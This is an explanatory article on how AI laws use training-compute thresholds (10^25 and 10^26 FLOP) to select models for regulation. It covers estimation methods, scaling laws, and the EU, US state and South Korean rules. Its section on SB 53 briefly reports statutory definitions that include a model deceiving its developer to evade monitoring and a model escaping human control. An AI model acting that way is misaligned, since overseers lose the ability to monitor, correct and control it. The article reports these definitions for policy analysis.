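# Training-compute thresholds in AI law and the risks they miss

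## What is training compute, and why do AI laws use it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Several AI laws impose duties when that number passes a threshold. The EU AI Act imposes its strictest duties, such as safety testing and reporting serious incidents, on models with "systemic risk". A general-purpose AI model, one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. President Trump revoked the order, but state legislators later reused its threshold to define what their laws call frontier models.

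A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a model or its developer. Regulators want to identify the models that deserve close scrutiny before anyone can examine them, and the size of the training run is one of the few relevant facts a developer knows that early.

### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers perform on numbers with a fractional part. In these laws it always measures a total, which causes confusion because chip makers quote the speed of their products in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculated that one Nvidia A100, a chip with a peak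 speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, one chip would need about a thousand years to reach the European threshold and ten thousand to reach the American one. Developers reach them in months by running thousands of chips in parallel.

During training, the chips adjust the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Most of the computation usually happens in pre-training, when a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer trains the model further so that it follows instructions, uses tools or reasons at length before answering. Post-training includes fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, often on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Outsiders can fine-tune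 models too, most freely when a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify it.

Once people start using the model, every answer takes more operations, which are called inference compute. One answer uses very little compute compared with a training run, but with enough users the total can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to the same law-journal article. The compute used to answer users does not count towards a training threshold.

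It is not settled how much of the compute beyond pre-training should count towards a legal threshold. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wanted laws to count pre-training only. They noted that fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent, and that the highest share they knew of was about 14 per cent, apart from one small robotics model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that Heim co-wrote, instead proposed counting by default every operation that contributes directly to the finished model's parameters. By then the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used roughly 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. Erben, Negele and colleagues admit that they would probably not have foreseen this a year earlier.

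### Two ways to get the number

For most language models a rough estimate needs only two inputs:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer uses about two to run the text forward through the model and predict the token, then about four to work backward and find out how each parameter should change.

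Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because its developer published both inputs. Meta's Llama Team, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gave 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reported the same figure, which is almost four times the EU threshold and well under half the US one. By the same arithmetic, the model crossed 10^25 after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through pre-training. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to push a model of this size past 10^26.

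The formula leaves out some details, notably the extra computation that long texts require. When Erben and colleagues included these for Llama, they got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6 per cent. The formula also works for older models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, and the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23. For a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters on any given token, N must be the number of active parameters, not the total.

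The other method estimates compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip, and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia gives that chip a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used, and Meta achieved about 400 trillion, so utilisation was around 40 per cent. The product is about 4.4 × 10^25 operations, some 17 per cent more than the formula gives. Such a gap is ordinary. Across 23 pairs of estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference is tolerable when legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart, unless a developer's training compute is close to one of them.

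An annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) covers both methods, and WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adds that providers must keep records of how they made their estimate. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both figures but lean towards the hardware method, because disclosing chip-hours exposes fewer trade secrets than disclosing parameters and data. However, chip-hours don't show what the operations were for, so if a law excludes some kinds of computation, developers can only separate them out by using the formula.

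### What scaling laws predict

The case for using training compute rests on scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers found by experiment. A model's loss falls along a smooth curve when developers train models of the same general design with more compute and split it sensibly between a larger model and more data. Loss measures the model's error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), one of the founding papers, contains tables of the best split. By one of its methods, a budget of 1.18 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU line, suits a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 7.1 trillion tokens.

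Developers commit a lot of money based on these curves. Before building its largest model, Meta's Llama Team trained many small ones on budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and found the best size at each budget. It then extrapolated to a run that used 3,800 times as much compute as the biggest trial. The extrapolation gave a best size of 402 billion parameters, and the team built the model with 405 billion.

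Legislators worry about what a model can do, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* notes that scaling laws typically predict loss rather than the score on any particular test. Forecasting a score required a second step, in which Meta used its earlier models to relate loss to accuracy. The resulting forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, was only slightly low. This is impressive, but it covers only one developer's training recipe and a skill that nobody considers dangerous.

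Other skills improve less evenly as compute grows. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Researchers disagree over whether such jumps are real or a product of all-or-nothing marking, which gives a nearly correct sum the same score as nonsense. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* sensibly argues that all-or-nothing results are often what matter, as with whether a self-driving car crashes. Whichever side is right, a regulator who knows only the operation count cannot tell whether a model can do a specific dangerous task.

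Compute is linked to risk only indirectly. Heim and Koessler say that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is tight, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". The last one depends largely on facts outside the model that scaling laws don't include, such as how many people want to misuse the model, whether it helps defenders more than attackers, and how well public institutions cope when something goes wrong. The Commission is similarly cautious about using compute to decide which models are general-purpose. Its guidelines, as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, describe training compute as an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", though the most appropriate one for now.

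The relationship between training compute and capability also changes over time, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. This improvement is called algorithmic efficiency. The law-journal article cites research on image classifiers and language models in which, every nine months, better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget.

### Why regulators might want it anyway

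Advocates of compute thresholds grant that compute measures risk badly, but argue that every other measure is worse as an initial filter. A regulator could in principle use test results, which are more closely related to danger, but a developer can train a model to do poorly on a known test while keeping the underlying skill, and it is hard to prove through testing that a model lacks a skill. Compute is harder to game because, with methods held fixed, a developer that uses less of it gets a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted.

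Timing may be the better argument for using compute. A model can't be tested until it exists, but the developer makes the decisions that determine the size of a training run before the run starts. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that a model will cross the compute threshold. If a government wants the model's parameters protected from theft during training, it needs a trigger that works by then.

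Outsiders can also check training compute, at least in principle. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and can report this without seeing the model or the data. But Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on its own clusters, so no cloud company could report that usage. Erben and colleagues say that the legal authority to obtain such data under the AI Act is unclear, and that thorough verification is probably out of reach without new legal frameworks or international agreements.

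The remaining advantage is that a high threshold spares those who cannot afford large runs. In March 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, estimated the cost of reaching the two thresholds in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He assumed H100 chips at $2 an hour, 40 per cent utilisation and a fast 8-bit number format, then added 50 per cent for bugs and failed starts. This gave $10.4 million for 10^25 operations and $104 million for 10^26. Without the added 50 per cent, his estimates are about $7 million and $70 million, the same as Heim and Koessler's. Meta's engineers achieved 400 trillion operations per second per chip, which suggests that Clark was optimistic about speed. At Meta's rate, 10^25 operations take 6.9 million chip-hours, or about $14 million at Clark's price, before any allowance for failures.

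Clark predicted from his figures that the EU would end up regulating more companies than it had expected, because many had already spent more than $10 million on a training run. Computation is also getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. A threshold fixed in FLOP therefore becomes cheaper to cross each year, so it protects fewer small developers over time.

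For these reasons, neither work supports using compute to determine a developer's final obligations. Heim and Koessler call it an "initial filter". They argue that a developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the authorities and test the model, and that the test results should then determine which safeguards stay. They point to similar rules in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration and only then makes a full assessment. The EU imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, without claiming that platforms become dangerous at exactly that number.

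The filter argument works well for a harmless model that crosses the threshold, because tests can show that it is harmless and the developer can then drop the precautions. It works much less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which get no further review unless another rule requires it. The AI Act has such a rule, which lets the Commission designate a model for the strict duties even if it is below the threshold. A threshold has a blind spot if it misses a whole kind of risky model or use wherever legislators set the number. One possible blind spot is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Another is a derivative model, which an outsider makes by modifying the weights of an existing model. A third is scaffolding, software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Each of these can add capability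 with few extra operations, or with none that a training threshold counts.

### The newest models or the dangerous ones

Whether a blind spot counts as a failure depends on the threshold's purpose, and two purposes are often confused. One is to find the most advanced current models, because nobody yet knows what they can do. The other is to find every model above a fixed level of danger, even if such models are old or common.

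When a legislature first sets a compute threshold, the same number can track both the newest models and a fixed level of capability, but the two aims soon require different numbers. The largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, so a threshold that tracks the newest models has to rise. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for any given capability, so a threshold that tracks a fixed capability has to fall. If training runs keep growing at that rate for three years and algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, a threshold that starts at 10^25 would have to rise to about 6 × 10^26 for the first aim and fall to about 6 × 10^23 for the second, a thousandfold gap. Heim and Koessler point out that danger need not follow capability exactly, so the second threshold can fall more slowly, or even rise, if society gets better at coping with what models can do.

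Erben and colleagues read the AI Act as leaning towards the first aim, because it defines the relevant capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models, which is a moving standard. But they think the EU still has to choose. They would prefer to use compute to pick out the top 10 to 20 models and to raise the threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 already covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

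Much of the disagreement over compute thresholds arises because some people want them to identify the most advanced models, while others want them to catch models with alarming skills. Critics who produce a small model with such a skill show that the threshold fails at the second aim. The usual reply is that the model is far from the most advanced of its day, which addresses only the first aim. Both sides can be correct, but a government concerned about the skill still needs another way to detect it.

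## What do the EU and US thresholds say?

The European and American laws differ more in what they require of developers than in their compute thresholds. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was the first legal instrument to use the 10^26 threshold. California's legislature used the same number in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and again in SB 53, which he signed in 2025. New York followed with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

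The EU uses a second, much lower threshold, 10^23, as a guide to which models count as general-purpose. The table shows the thresholds as of October 2026 and includes South Korea, which also uses 10^26.

| Instrument | Number and what counts | Who bears the duties | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | More than 10^25 FLOP, including fine-tuning and the generation of private training data | Any provider of such a model; no money test | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
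| EU AI Act, general-purpose tier | More than 10^23 FLOP as an indication; only operations that directly update the parameters | Providers of models that generate language, or images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Same dates |
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Companies training or planning such models | Report plans, security measures and test results to the federal government | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
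| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations | Developers whose training run also cost over $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | All frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Release reports and incident reports; for large developers, a public safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
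| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports and a disclosure statement | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10^26 FLOP in training | Operators of systems that also meet tests of technology and risk | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the ministry | In force since 22 January 2026 |

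### The European presumption

The legal test in the EU AI Act is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The operation count is only evidence of this, and a model above the threshold is presumed to have such capabilities. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026, left that presumption unchanged, as shown by the European Commission's official page *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026.

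The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no compute threshold. Negotiators agreed on one in December 2023, a few weeks after Biden signed his order. The Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models and describes it as an initial value.

A developer has to estimate its training compute before the main pre-training run begins. According to the European Commission's guidelines, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, and must keep monitoring its compute use if the first estimate is below it. The Commission accepts any estimation method the developer believes is accurate within 30 per cent. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith could therefore have used nearly 1.2 × 10^25 and crossed the threshold.

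A developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must show that its model falls short of the most advanced models, using test results or, if training is unfinished, forecasts from scaling laws. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The strict duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees with the developer, the duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

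The Commission will not exempt a model from the strict tier because its developer has made it safe. It treats safeguards as a way of fulfilling the tier's duties, so they can't also be a reason for exemption. In the filter that Heim and Koessler proposed, by contrast, tests for danger determine which precautions stay. A European developer leaves the strict tier by proving that its model is behind the best models, but such a model can still be dangerous. The Commission would then have to use its separate power to designate the model.

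None of the three state laws has such a procedure. A foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train counts as a frontier model under California's law even if it performs badly.

Many more models fall under the Act's lighter duties for general-purpose models. The guidelines treat a model as probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its front, describes models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose. The Commission based the 10^23 figure on how much compute such models typically use.

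Two of the eight models in its calculation show why it preferred compute to parameter count. One has only 600 million parameters but is above the threshold, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 operations. The other has 3.8 billion parameters, about six times as many, but is below the threshold because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

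The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), which compares the draft and final texts. The Commission raised it to 10^23 because its examples of models below that level came from universities and non-profit groups that had trained them purely for research. The final threshold is still a thousandth of the American one, and it is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 can be.

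Providers of general-purpose models must document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

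### What counts towards the number

Two laws with the same threshold can cover different models if they count different operations. For the systemic-risk tier, the European Commission wants developers to include all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model or an earlier version of the same one. If a developer generates 100 private samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the operations for all 100.

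This is broader than the default that Erben, Negele and colleagues proposed, which counts operations that contribute directly to the finished parameters. The Commission uses that narrower count only for its 10^23 threshold.

The guidelines also list what developers may leave out:

- safety tests and other diagnostic work
- failed experiments, and research that only taught the engineers something
- publicly accessible synthetic data
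- auxiliary models, such as those that grade a model's answers during training
- the training of a parent model used for distillation

The exemption for parent models greatly lowers the compute count for small models distilled from large ones. The developer must count the operations that produced its private training examples, but not the far larger number used to train the large model.

The state laws are briefer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. New York and Illinois copied California's wording, which includes post-training but doesn't mention synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would have excluded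 post-training in 2024.

A developer might spend 8 × 10^25 operations on training and another 3 × 10^25 on generating private training data. The European method counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. In California the developer could argue that the data came before the training run and that its model, at 8 × 10^25, is not a frontier model. The wording of the California law leaves room for this argument, but a court might reject it because developers could then avoid a law meant to cover the whole training effort by moving work into data generation.

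All three states count integer as well as floating-point operations, as the executive order did. Some chips can do AI arithmetic on whole numbers, so this wording stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by changing the number format. The AI Act mentions only floating-point operations.

### From the executive order to the veto

The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 applied to planned training runs as well as current ones. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and how the model performed when testers tried to make it misbehave. The order did not require them to change a model or withhold it from release.

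The order gave no reason for choosing 10^26. No publicly known model had reached that level, so the reporting duty was aimed at the next generation of models. The number was provisional, since the Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace it with technical conditions and keep them up to date. The order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

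By then California legislators had already tried to attach much heavier duties to the threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second clause would have covered later models that reached the same performance with fewer operations because of more efficient algorithms. Amendments removed that clause and added a cost test, so the final bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing.

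The two tests were close to equivalent at the time, since 10^26 operations cost $104 million by Clark's estimate and about $140 million at the speed Meta's engineers achieved. They diverge as computation gets cheaper. Once the $140 million run costs $70 million, a developer can train a model with up to 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the cost test applies. Over time, a cost test therefore exempts more powerful models, while a fixed operation count covers models that are less expensive to train.

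SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to write a safety protocol and build in the ability to shut the model down. The developer could not have released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. From 2026 the developer would have needed an outside audit every year. The state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, so the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been at least $10 million for any covered model.

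Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model without considering where people used the system, whether it made critical decisions or whether it handled sensitive data.

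Newsom's point about small models implies that a law should also cover models below the threshold. His point about use implies that it should be less strict with large models used for harmless work. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, changed the weight of the duties but did neither of these things. It keeps the 10^26 threshold, contains no test of how people use a model, and places no duties on the developers of smaller models.

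The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or less advanced models, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. I don't think that answers Newsom's objection, because SB 53 misses dangerous small models just as SB 1047 would have.

### One template in three states

The Assembly made its main amendments to SB 53 on 5 September 2025, just over three weeks before Newsom signed it, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature (2025). According to a summary by the California State Assembly, the amendments eased the burden on smaller companies by requiring only large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Those with less than $500 million in revenue would have to provide a simpler report.

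The statute defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells little can therefore train a very advanced model and stay in the category with lighter obligations.

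Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, listing facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. The developer must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

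A large developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

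The framework must cover matters such as how the developer recognises dangerous capabilities and protects unreleased model weights, but the developer decides what level of risk is acceptable. The developer also sends the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models internally.

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, was much closer to SB 1047. It covered models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* contrasts this clause with California's law, which does not address distillation. The act also prohibited large developers from deploying a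 model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original text with one based on SB 53 and removed the cost test, the ban on risky deployment and the distillation clause. None of the three state laws now has a special rule for distilled models.

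New York kept some requirements of its own. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle risks. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but not the models it is training.

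Illinois came next, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states as using the "same core regulatory template", and their definitions of a frontier model are almost word for word the same. Another Illinois bill, Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026), also borrowed SB 53's title and its plan for a public computing cluster, which would have been called ILCompute where California's is called CalCompute.

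SB 315 adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's framework and transparency requirements. Because developers write their own frameworks, a developer could pass by making modest commitments and meeting them.

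California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Alston & Bird, 2026), and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. All three could face federal challenges. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order cannot itself repeal a state statute, so the laws stand unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

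South Korea has also adopted the American threshold of 10^26, which it set by decree under its AI Basic Act. The duties tied to that threshold apply only if a system also uses the most advanced technology and threatens broad, serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights.

### What a developer owes at 10^26

Suppose a company with $300 million in yearly revenue trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it everywhere. In the EU, it must meet the full set of systemic-risk duties and should have notified the Commission before the main training run. In California, it must provide a short report on release day and give prompt notice of any critical incident. If its revenue passes $500 million, it needs a full safety framework from the following year, even though the model is the same. From 2028, it would also need an auditor for Illinois.

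Under the executive order, the same company would have reported its plans and test results to the federal government and could then have released any model it chose. SB 1047 could have stopped the release. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls in the EU's strictest tier but creates no duties under any of the state laws.

The penalties differ even more. The AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the maximums in New York's original act were ten times as high, and California's limit is $1 million per violation.

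In New York and Illinois, the penalties for failing to publish a report or disclose an incident apply only to large frontier developers. The company with $300 million in revenue is legally required to do both, but the attorney general cannot seek those fines if it does neither.

The laws also differ in how they use the early warning that a compute threshold makes possible. The executive order and the AI Act both give the government information about a model before training ends. In the three states, a company can become a frontier developer as soon as training starts, and a large frontier developer's framework must cover the security of unreleased weights. But the report on each model is not due until release, so state officials could learn that a model exists on the same day as its first customers, unless it appears earlier in an incident report or a summary of internal use.

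### Who can change the numbers

The Commission can amend the EU threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Article 51 requires the Commission to do so when better algorithms or more efficient hardware mean the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. The threshold was still 10^25 in the official text of late July 2026.

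California's Department of Technology cannot update the definitions itself, but by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it must advise the legislature on whether to do so. According to AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. An operation count does well on all of these criteria, while a test of dangerous capabilities does badly on most of them. The department must also take account of thresholds in federal law and international standards, which could lead it to recommend a number already chosen elsewhere.

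New York's new office will publish recommended changes starting in 2028, and Illinois's emergency management agency will do so starting in 2029. New York's office can also add reporting requirements through its own rules, but the definition of a frontier model is in the statute.

Both the Commission and the California legislature have largely chosen to track the most advanced models. In its guidelines, the Commission expects the standard for high-impact capabilities to move as models improve, rather than stay at a fixed level of ability. California's review is meant to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the thresholds were raised to keep up, more of the smaller models that worried Newsom would fall below them.

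## Which models do the thresholds cover today?

By mid-2025, 33 publicly known models had probably reached the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Only two or three have public estimates above 10^26, the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. These counts come from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI development. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so most of the compute figures are estimates, and some are little more than informed guesses.

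### Who is on Epoch's list

Epoch looked at recent releases from companies with enough chips for very large training runs, benchmark leaderboards, and the most downloaded language models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. To find models from lesser-known developers, it searched for any that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to have reached 10^25. It counted each model once, even if developers had built variants of it.

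Twelve developers made the 33 models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of them, and Chinese companies for four. Mistral, a French company with two models on the list, is the only developer based in the EU. Three of the 33 generate video and the rest are language models. Epoch also searched for audio, biology and game-playing models of this size and found none.

Epoch rates nine of its estimates as high-precision, fourteen as low-precision and ten as speculative. It rated most of the nine as high-precision because it knew the number of parameters and the amount of training data, as with Llama 3.1 405B. Eight of the speculative entries, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, have no compute figure. Epoch included them because they performed well and their developers had enough chips for a training run of that size.

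When a developer disclosed too little, Epoch often estimated training compute from test scores. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute was known. It then used the curve to find the compute that matched the unknown model's score, and took the median across benchmarks. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method placed two models above the EU threshold when they were actually below it. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese open-weight model, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25. One of the smaller models in Meta's Llama 3 family took 6.3 × 10^24, but the estimate was 2.0 × 10^25.

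Errors of that size can easily put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Epoch used test scores to estimate Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.6 × 10^25 each, so either could be below 10^25. It lists another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out. Some decisions also depended on judgement. Inflection-2.5's developer said the model took 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch raised the figure to 10^25 because an older model from the same company had used that much and performed worse.

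The list has only two estimates above 10^26. The estimate for Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is 4.6 × 10^26, which Epoch rates as high-precision. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is speculative, and Epoch's explanation gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. xAI's next model, Grok 4, makes a third, at about 5 × 10^26.

Many more models are large enough for the EU's lighter tier. Epoch AI counted at least 324 that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025 (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025).

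### The missing models of 2026

Epoch AI's list stops in mid-2025, so it has no estimates for 2026 flagships such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In September 2026, Epoch still named the training run for Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known. It estimated that the training compute of the most advanced language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached roughly 3 × 10^27 operations by September 2026. Either growth has slowed, or companies have used much more compute without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate the amount.

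Legal filings give limited information about which developers are covered. A company that publishes a safety framework to comply with SB 53 acknowledges that it is a large frontier developer, and therefore that it has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It doesn't have to say which model or how much compute the model used. Some developers also published voluntary frameworks before the law took effect, so a framework doesn't show that a developer is covered unless the company says it wrote the document for SB 53. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework.

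In the EU, developers notify the European Commission privately. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, it must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Such a list would settle which models the EU treats as covered, though it need not give their training compute. As of October 2026, it is hard to tell from public sources which models, if any, the Commission has listed.

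### Checking what developers report

An inspector with full access to a company's data centres would still struggle to work out the legal total, because much of the computation done there doesn't count. Suppose a developer abandons a training run after 6 × 10^24 operations, then starts again and finishes the new run in 8 × 10^24. Its chips have performed 1.4 × 10^25 operations, but if the first run qualifies as a failed experiment under the Commission's guidelines, only the second run counts and the model is below the EU threshold. The guidelines also exclude auxiliary models, which causes the same problem, because a model that grades another model's answers runs on the same chips during the same training run. SB 53 mentions neither failed runs nor auxiliary models, so a developer close to 10^26 operations has to decide for itself what to count.

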